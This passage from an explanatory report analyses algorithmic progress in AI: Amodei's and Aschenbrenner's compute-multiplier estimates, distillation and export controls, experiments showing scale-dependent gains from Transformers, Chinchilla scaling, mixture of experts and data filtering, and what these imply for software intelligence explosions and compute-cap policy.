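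Amodei also writes that DeepSeek was not much more resource-constrained than US companies, and that US export controls were not the main reason it innovated. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called the chip embargo the company's main constraint, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). Liang's comment suggests that DeepSeek was more constrained than Amodei implies, but it supports Amodei's larger point that chips matter.

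At the growth rates Amodei gives, a tenfold lead doesn't last long. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that spending on models was rising about 10x a year while the cost of a given level of intelligence fell 4x. Together, these increase what the money buys by 40x a year. A lab with a tenth of the leader's budget and equally good methods would reach the leader's present level in seven or eight months. Amodei responds that a temporary lead could become a lasting one because AI systems can eventually help build smarter AI systems. He presents this as a possibility, and the importance of the export controls depends heavily on it.

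### Copying, theft and distillation

The argument so far assumes that a follower has to pay for its own progress along the curve. It could instead copy the leader's methods, steal the finished model, or distill it. Amodei takes no position in the essay on reports that DeepSeek distilled Western models. But he warned the Council on Foreign Relations about industrial espionage, saying that some secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code. Aschenbrenner stresses in Situational Awareness that a trained model is just a large file, so a thief can avoid the cost of training. The thief would still need chips to run the model, so chip controls would limit how many copies could run at once.

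Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), examined whether followers can make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A shortcut closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Copying methods gives followers little advantage, because leaders copy too. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. New inventions may favor the leader, because it can run more experiments and because some gains, such as the Transformer's, grow with compute.

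Distillation is a bigger problem for Amodei's argument, because only followers have a better model to learn from. How well it works depends on the size of the model being trained. Epoch AI reports that R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. After training on R1's outputs, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The savings also vary by subject, from several-fold on a test of graduate-level science to more than a hundredfold on high-school competition mathematics.

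Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed to match a broad set of abilities severalfold, but not tenfold. A fivefold saving would shrink a tenfold compute gap to twofold and cut the leader's advantage on Amodei's curve from 20 points to 6. That would remove most of the benefit of having more chips, at least while leaders sell access to their best models. Leaders could stop selling that access, and distilled models often do better on the benchmarks they are trained for than in general use. Even so, chip controls alone protect much less of a lead than Amodei's curve suggests.

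### Amodei in February 2026

When Amodei spoke to Patel again in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he didn't use the term "compute multiplier" or update his 4x figure. He restated a hypothesis from 2017 that clever techniques don't matter very much and that progress depends on a few things, including raw compute, broad and plentiful data, and a training objective that can scale.

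He also says that reinforcement learning, the new paradigm of 2024, now scales like pretraining. Scores on mathematics contests and a wide variety of other tasks rise with the logarithm of training time. The trend seems to be another straight line, but we can't tell from this whether better methods change its slope.

Amodei comes closest to the subject of multipliers when he discusses what happens once training budgets stop growing. He expects algorithms to keep improving while each new model costs roughly as much as the last. As with Aschenbrenner's count, any progress that really comes from larger training runs would then stop.

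On export controls, Amodei complains that the US still sells chips to China because there is so much money in it. Patel suggests that few technologies spread as fast as progress in AI algorithms. Amodei agrees that coding is moving fast but says some other parts of AI research are not.

### The two authors compared

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead of China, and their estimates of yearly algorithmic progress are close once you allow for hardware. They disagree about whether algorithmic secrets or chips matter more.

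| | Aschenbrenner | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | OOMs of effective compute | Dollars needed to reach a given score |
| Yearly rate | 0.5 OOMs (3.2x) | About 4x (0.6 OOMs), including hardware |
| What counts as algorithmic | Gains that give a better base model for the same compute; "unhobbling" is separate | Better architectures and more efficient running; new paradigms are separate |
| Largest single gain expected | Very roughly 10x, for a breakthrough like the Transformer | About 10x, once in a while |
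| Hedges | Large error bars; training data may run out; some gains depend on scale | The rate is a guess; ideas "typically" shift the curve; one curve hides differences between models |
| Chips or secrets | Secrets will soon matter more than a 10x or 100x larger cluster | Access to millions of chips will decide who leads, so enforce the export controls |

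## Tests of whether gains stay constant as compute grows (2025 to 2026)

Since 2025, several research teams have trained models at different scales to find out whether gains measured in small models carry over to large ones. They found that most refinements of the Transformer multiply effective compute by roughly the same factor at every scale tested. The gain from the Transformer itself is far larger at large scale, while the gain from filtering the training data is smaller.

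### A first attempt with two model sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts until compute is large. From published results, they estimated gains of 20x to 50x for the Transformer and 7x to 11x for mixture of experts, and classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances gave smaller gains, with about 1.7x each for layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which encode word order.

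Josephson (2025), a member of the team, compared these figures with Amodei's multiplier sizes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* He guessed that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain in the history of language models.

The team then trained small versions of GPT-2 and measured how much compute each method saved:

| Method | Classed as | 50M parameters | 110M parameters |
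|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |

(FlashAttention makes better use of a chip's memory, which saves time but hardly any FLOPs.)

Sanderson and colleagues take these results as support for their classification, but the results fit it poorly. The combined "independent" gain fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size. Neither "dependent" method beat the baseline, though this test could hardly have shown their benefits, because multi-query attention mainly reduces the resources needed to run a finished model and sparse attention mainly helps with very long texts. The last two multipliers in the right-hand column are also puzzling,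 because both methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the team's definition should give a multiplier of at least 1.

All the models trained for 50,000 steps, far short of the roughly 600,000 that the full-size version needs to converge, so some of the change between sizes may come from stopping early. Two model sizes are also too few to fit a slope.

### LSTMs and Transformers compared on text

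Gundlach and colleagues, a group based mainly at MIT, ran the comparison over a wider range. They trained LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

The scaling exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. These values make α′/α − 1 in the formula for f(C) about 0.39, so the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. On the fitted curves, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the advantage is about 77x.

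Refinements to the Transformer since 2017 barely changed the slope. The team built a "Retro" Transformer with the older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern design, a difference they treat as negligible. That difference would make the modern design's advantage grow by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute, and nearly double over a millionfold increase. Replacing the standard optimizer, AdamW, with the older SGD also left the slope nearly unchanged.

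### Gains that don't multiply

Gundlach and colleagues also removed improvements one at a time from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The normalization change gave a gain of up to 1.87x, AdamW 1.67x over SGD, rotary embeddings 1.44x and a newer activation function 1.17x. Learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

If the separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55x as efficient as the Retro version, but the measured figure was 1.33x. The whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer would be a 21.7x gain, but the measured gain was 7.9x.

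They compare this to swapping a car's engine. A Model T engine in a modern car might run even worse than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Judging the modern engine by that swap would overestimate its value, and removing one component from a modern network overestimates that component's value in the same way.

### Chinchilla's uneven gain

The Chinchilla correction depends on scale in a different way. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most extra compute into larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27. The Chinchilla paper found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

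Gundlach and colleagues took the Chinchilla loss formula as correct and calculated how much compute a developer following Kaplan's rule would waste:

M(C) = 1.85×10^(−20) · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

This gives a saving of 2.6x at 10^16 FLOPs, almost none at 10^19, 3.7x at 1.3×10^22 and 46x at 10^25. The two fractions shrink at different rates, so the saving first falls and then rises, and no single change of exponent describes it. The 46x figure is hypothetical, because it assumes developers would have followed Kaplan's rule up to 10^25 FLOPs. The team notes that it's unclear which rule many developers used.

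### The total by 2023

At small scale, these improvements produce a surprisingly small combined gain. Multiplying the measured 7.9x by rough published values for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers (which split text into pieces) gives about 76x, while Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000x for 2012 to 2023.

Extending the fitted curves to a 2023 budget of 1.3×10^22 FLOPs closes most of that gap. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule contributes 352x, Chinchilla 3.7x and everything else 2.6x, for a total of about 3,360x. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms. At 10^16 FLOPs the total would be only about 20x, less than the 32x expected from ten years of chip improvement under Moore's law.

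The total is equivalent to 2.1x a year, compared with 2.8x in Ho and colleagues' estimate. Much of the total came from larger training runs and needed no new ideas.

### Progress relative to which algorithm?

Suppose a lab trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and increases only the compute, by the historical trend of about 4x a year. The model's compute multiplier grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2x when measured against a dense Transformer, which uses the whole network for every piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues call this reference dependence.

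When all multipliers are constant, the choice of reference algorithm doesn't affect the yearly rate, because replacing one reference with another multiplies every figure by the same factor. But if improvements depend on scale, a rate such as half an OOM a year has no definite meaning until you name the reference algorithm, and a fast rate measured against an old algorithm doesn't mean that a lab will improve on its current method.

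### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest training runs in the study used roughly 10^17 FLOPs, so the 2023 total depends on extrapolating the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the slopes change the total a lot. If the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curve held fixed at 10^16 FLOPs, the total would range from 485x to 35,860x.

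The fitted exponents are uncertain by at most 0.001. Tuning is a bigger risk, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The team did check that a two-layer LSTM performed worse than the single-layer one they used. Their result also agrees in direction with Droppo and Elibol's findings for speech models.

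The estimate has already changed. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gave 6,930x for the same period, about twice the current figure. Epoch AI quotes an even earlier version, with over 20,000x at 10^23 FLOPs. The conclusion that most of the gain depends on scale has held up better. The Transformer and Chinchilla accounted for most of the logarithmic total throughout the 25% test.

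Critics object that the team tested about half a dozen innovations, when the field has produced more than 40. The Muon optimizer, for example, may give a 2x gain by itself. The team replies that many of these innovations came after 2023, while it was trying to explain an estimate that ends that year. This is a fair defense of the historical result, but it doesn't show whether gains from newer methods also depend on scale.

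### Mixture of experts

Mixture of experts is the obvious technique to test, because most of the recent leading open models use it. Gundlach and colleagues didn't train such models and instead assumed a constant 2x gain based on earlier publications. Two larger studies found bigger gains that grow with compute.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, ran over 100 experiments with models of up to 3.7 billion parameters. They estimate that the best mixture-of-experts design saves 20x in compute over a dense Transformer at 10^20 FLOPs and over 40x beyond 10^25. Clark and colleagues had concluded in 2022 that the advantage disappears in large enough models, but they had trained every model on the same amount of data, which left the large ones undertrained. When Krajewski and colleagues increased the data along with model size, the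 advantage grew with scale.

For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group trained over 300 models and fitted a formula for the multiplier. The formula predicted a multiplier of more than 7x at 10^22 FLOPs, well above the compute budgets used for the fit. They tested the prediction on a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters at a time. After training on the same trillion tokens (pieces of text), it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, which took over seven times as much compute to train. This is better evidence than an extrapolation alone, but it tests the gain at only one scale, so it doesn't show how the gain changes with compute.

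The gain from mixture of experts grows slowly with compute in both studies. A rise from 20x to 40x over five orders of magnitude is about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute, and the formula from Tian and colleagues implies roughly 25%. By comparison, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 140% for each tenfold increase. The gain from mixture of experts is therefore mostly a large constant factor, with a mild dependence on scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also describes cases in which adding experts mainly changes the constant, not the exponent.

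### Data filtering and better datasets

Developers usually filter web text heavily before training on it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that filtering helps less as compute grows and eventually hurts. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and compared it with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but models of 330 million parameters or more did best on it when given enough compute.

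A strict filter leaves so little text that a large run has to repeat it many times. Large models also seem able to keep junk from interfering with what they learn from good text. Some even improved when the team added documents with the words in random order, perhaps because such documents still show which words occur together.

Mohri and colleagues project that, for the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered data will beat using a standard filter at around 10^30 FLOPs, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current runs. This projection is very rough because it extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. If it's right, filtering will keep helping for years, but its multiplier will fall as compute grows.

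At small scale, data can matter more than the model. In an experiment published in September 2026, researchers combined public model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and trained with up to 10^19 FLOPs. They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. Better data gave a 12.0x gain, and better model recipes gave 3.7x. Gundlach and colleagues cite the experiment as a sign that newer datasets may have a larger effect.

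Those two figures multiply to 44x, but the newest recipe and dataset together gave only about 15x, so here too multiplying the separate gains overstates the total. The experimenters also caution that the balance could shift at larger scales, because small models have little capacity to waste on bad text and many model improvements matter mainly for keeping large runs stable.

### Progress at fixed compute

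Aschenbrenner's scenario of 5 or more OOMs of algorithmic progress in a year requires AI researchers to find large gains without waiting for larger training runs. Forecasters often model this with a number r, where doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, automated researchers could speed up their own improvement, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. Some existing estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it.

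Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, argues that these estimates credit research with gains that came from larger training runs, which makes r too high. He also thinks they assume too slow a rate of progress (3x a year, while he guesses 10x), which makes r too low. On balance, he finds an explosion less likely than he did before, and he gives about a 15% chance to 5 OOMs of software progress in a year.

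Better data could get around the limit. Ho observes that capabilities recently improved without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. If he is right, automated researchers might make fast progress by building better training tasks.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, argues that scale dependence could make fast progress at fixed compute either less or more likely. Using the older figures from Gundlach and colleagues, it reports that efficiency rose 21,400x from 2017 to 2025 as compute actually grew, but only 155x with compute held at 10^18 FLOPs. Holding compute fixed lengthens the doubling time for efficiency from about 7 months to 13, and nearly all of the remaining gain comes from the switch to the Transformer. If the future resembles the past,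 progress at fixed compute will be slow.

But if each new scale makes new algorithms worthwhile, researchers working with 10^32 FLOPs might find many that are useless at 10^27. A method discovered late would also deliver its full large-scale gain at once. These are good reasons to be less certain, but nobody has measured how many such methods exist, while the case for slower progress is at least based on small experiments.

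Josephson argues that the biggest advances need a lot of compute to develop and test, so fixed compute would hold automated researchers back. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, replied that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs to what works at large scale. The Transformer partly supports Davidson. On the fitted curves from Gundlach and colleagues, it falls behind the LSTM only below about 10^13 FLOPs, so even a tiny experiment would have shown that it was better. But researchers needed experiments at several scales to show how much better it would become.

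Forethought also draws two conclusions for policy. The first concerns a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOPs and also restrict algorithmic research, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls about 3x a year. If much of that fall depends on growing training runs, the cap would stay effective for longer and the research restrictions would be less necessary. The second is that plans to slow algorithmic progress while compute keeps growing would work less well, because at large scale even a poor implementation of a better method can clearly beat the old one.
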